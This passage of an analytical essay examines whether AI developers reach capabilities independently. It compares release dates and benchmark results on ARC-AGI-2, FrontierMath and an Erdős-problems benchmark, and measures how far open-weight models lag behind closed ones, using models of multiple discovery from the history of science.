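All the dates so far are release dates, and developers have capabilities before they release them. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3 has a publication date of 20 December 2024 but a release date of 16 April 2025. If OpenAI reached a score of 145 on the earlier date, it led Google by five and a half months rather than 50 days, and no other developer reached it within three months. The o3 that OpenAI announced may not have been as good as the version it released, so the date it reached 145 could lie anywhere between the two.

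Rivals also affect each other's release dates without learning about each other's methods. The clearest example comes from late 2025, when models from three developers scored above 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning designed to be hard to pass by memorization. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) compares the developers' own figures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, scored 31.1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released six days later, scored 37.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December, scored 52.9%.

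Three developers reached the capability within 23 days, probably independently. Nobody trains a new model from scratch in that time, so the followers can't have copied Gemini 3 Pro. But the release dates were probably linked. Buntz also cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" over the competition and fast-tracked GPT-5.2. OpenAI might have released it weeks or months later if Google had released nothing.

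OpenAI reached 50% before both rivals. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.8% when it came out eight weeks later, according to DropThe's *Claude Just Beat ChatGPT on Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post and a weaker source than the others. The choice of threshold therefore matters here too, because results from the same test over nearly the same months could be used to argue for a common date at 30% or a clear leader at 50%.

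Results on mathematics tests are similar. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished problems, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two models came out 47 days apart. They are also the two generations of models that passed 160 on the index, so their FrontierMath scores add little evidence about how developers search.

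### How far behind the followers are

Lags between groups of developers average over many models, so they depend less on any one threshold. Most available figures compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with the best *closed* ones, which only the developer can run.

| Comparison | Lag | Date of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Open behind closed, capabilities index | about 3 months | October 2025 |
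| Open behind closed, capabilities index | 4 months on average since January 2026 | May 2026 |
| Open behind closed, cyber skills (UK AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months | August 2026 |
| Open behind closed, furniture assembly | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Open behind closed, cyber skills (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Chinese behind American, capabilities index | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) | late 2025 or after |

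Most of these come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies. The UK figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) and the Chinese one from Epoch AI.

The four-month figure may understate how far open models lag behind the frontier. When Epoch AI calculated it, the average gap was also eight index points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. More recently, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 157.33 in July 2026, a little over four months after OpenAI passed that score with GPT-5.4 Pro.

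Independent search at a constant rate would not easily produce a steady lag of four to seven months, because followers would finish first fairly often. But Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States. A compute shortfall of a third to a half would produce about the same lag, but the Chinese developers' actual shortfall seems to be much bigger. A follower might also need about that long to study a new model and build something similar. This seems the most plausible of the simple explanations for the followers as a group, though it does not explain how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep pace with one another.

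Scores may also make followers look closer than they are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although it passed o1-preview's score within about four months. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open models from 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. By that standard, the first open developer to catch up took much longer than the index suggests.

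### Sixty-eight apples

The benchmark in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is the nearest match in AI to Price's apple tree, because it has a fixed set of possible discoveries and a record of failures.

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of them, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Each AI model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

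Epoch AI ran five models on 68 problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. In the terms used for the historical lists, there were two singletons and 66 nulltons, so μ was 2/68, or about 0.03.

With μ that low, Price's model would produce a doublet in about one of every 35 such experiments, so the absence of doublets gives no information about whether successes are independent. The result also doesn't mean that two developers are far apart in capability, because all five models would have had the same score if Astra had failed on two problems.

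The low μ also depends on the requirement for a Lean proof. An OpenAI model's written proof settling Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model might find the right argument for one of the 68 problems but run out of money while formalizing it.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and the results are more revealing than the scores. Astra solved five problems at least once:

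| Problem | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 |
| The other 63 | 172 | 0 |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%. If every problem had offered the same 7% chance, Astra should have solved about 13 different problems, and six successes out of six on one of them would have been nearly impossible. Instead, some problems are easy for Astra and most are beyond its ability. This supports the mixed Poisson model over Price's. The number of nulltons is also known here, whereas it usually has to be inferred. Budgets and model setup varied between attempts, which probably made some difference, but not enough to produce this pattern. The budget mattered on Problem 1, for example, because both solutions cost more than the $300 that the benchmark allows.

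By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 nulltons had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks solutions by both people and AI systems. Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The nullton share of these 68 problems depends on when the count stops, since it fell from 100% in August to 75% in October.

Epoch AI can also use the benchmark to get around forestalling, by giving a solved problem to a model that has had no access to the solution. As of late October, every model it had tested had training data that ended in June 2026 or earlier, before anyone solved any of the 68 problems. Any solution such a model finds is a new discovery for that model, even if someone published a proof weeks before. Testing models from several developers this way would produce a complete table of grades, including grades 0 and 1. So far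 the published comparison covers only two developers.

### Problems that more than one system solved

Other tests have enough successes to show how much repeated runs overlap. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice attempted 48 very hard problems with known answers from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It solved six in each run and eight in all, so it solved four in both runs. If all 48 problems had been equally hard for the model, the expected overlap would have been less than one problem. The biologists' method for counting fish gives an estimate of 6 × 6 / 4, or nine, for the number of problems the model could solve, one more than it had already solved.

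Different models overlap in the same way. A few months later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Four of those 15 had never been solved by any model, so earlier models had solved the other 11.

In First Proof, mathematicians set problems that they have solved but not yet published. In the second round, four AI systems tried ten problems, and 30 referees judged the answers without knowing who wrote them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got six or seven right by itself. The other three therefore added at most one problem between them. The systems may succeed on the same easy problems, or the other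 three may simply have solved very little.

Open problems make it harder to tell whether developers reached a capability together, because the first announcement can influence later attempts. In August 2026 OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten open problems, including a proof that non-sofic groups exist. Whether they do had been a central question in group theory. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable later proved the same result in ordinary chat sessions, bringing the total to three models from two developers.

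A historian might attribute the later two to contagion, since the people who ran them knew the problem was solvable and which answer to aim for. Thezvi's explanation is that the main obstacle is often just asking the right question.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger set of results. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that an unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems and produced 372 groups of results, using an average of about three hours of computing per solution. If each group counts as one solved problem, the success rate is 9%. One user claimed that his own agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, Astra and Sol, had already solved some of the problems. He may be right, but a few claimed duplicates aren't enough to estimate a rate of duplication. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't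 released data on which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve. Only 127 of the solved problems come with proofs that a computer can check.

Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions of this kind "a numerator without a denominator". The historical lists omit failures too. This matters less for the capabilities index, which includes scores for developers' weak models, although a company can still choose not to release a model that disappointed it.

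The proof about distances in the plane bears most directly on whether discoveries come when their time is ripe. OpenAI announced it on 20 May 2026 as the work of an unnamed internal model. A mathematician then got GPT-5.5 Pro to reproduce it, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, so anyone who paid for it had nearly four weeks to try the problem before the announcement. It isn't clear how much knowing the answer helped the mathematician. If it helped only a little, the proof was a ripe apple in Price's sense. A very large number of people could have found it, but as far as anyone knows, none of them had.
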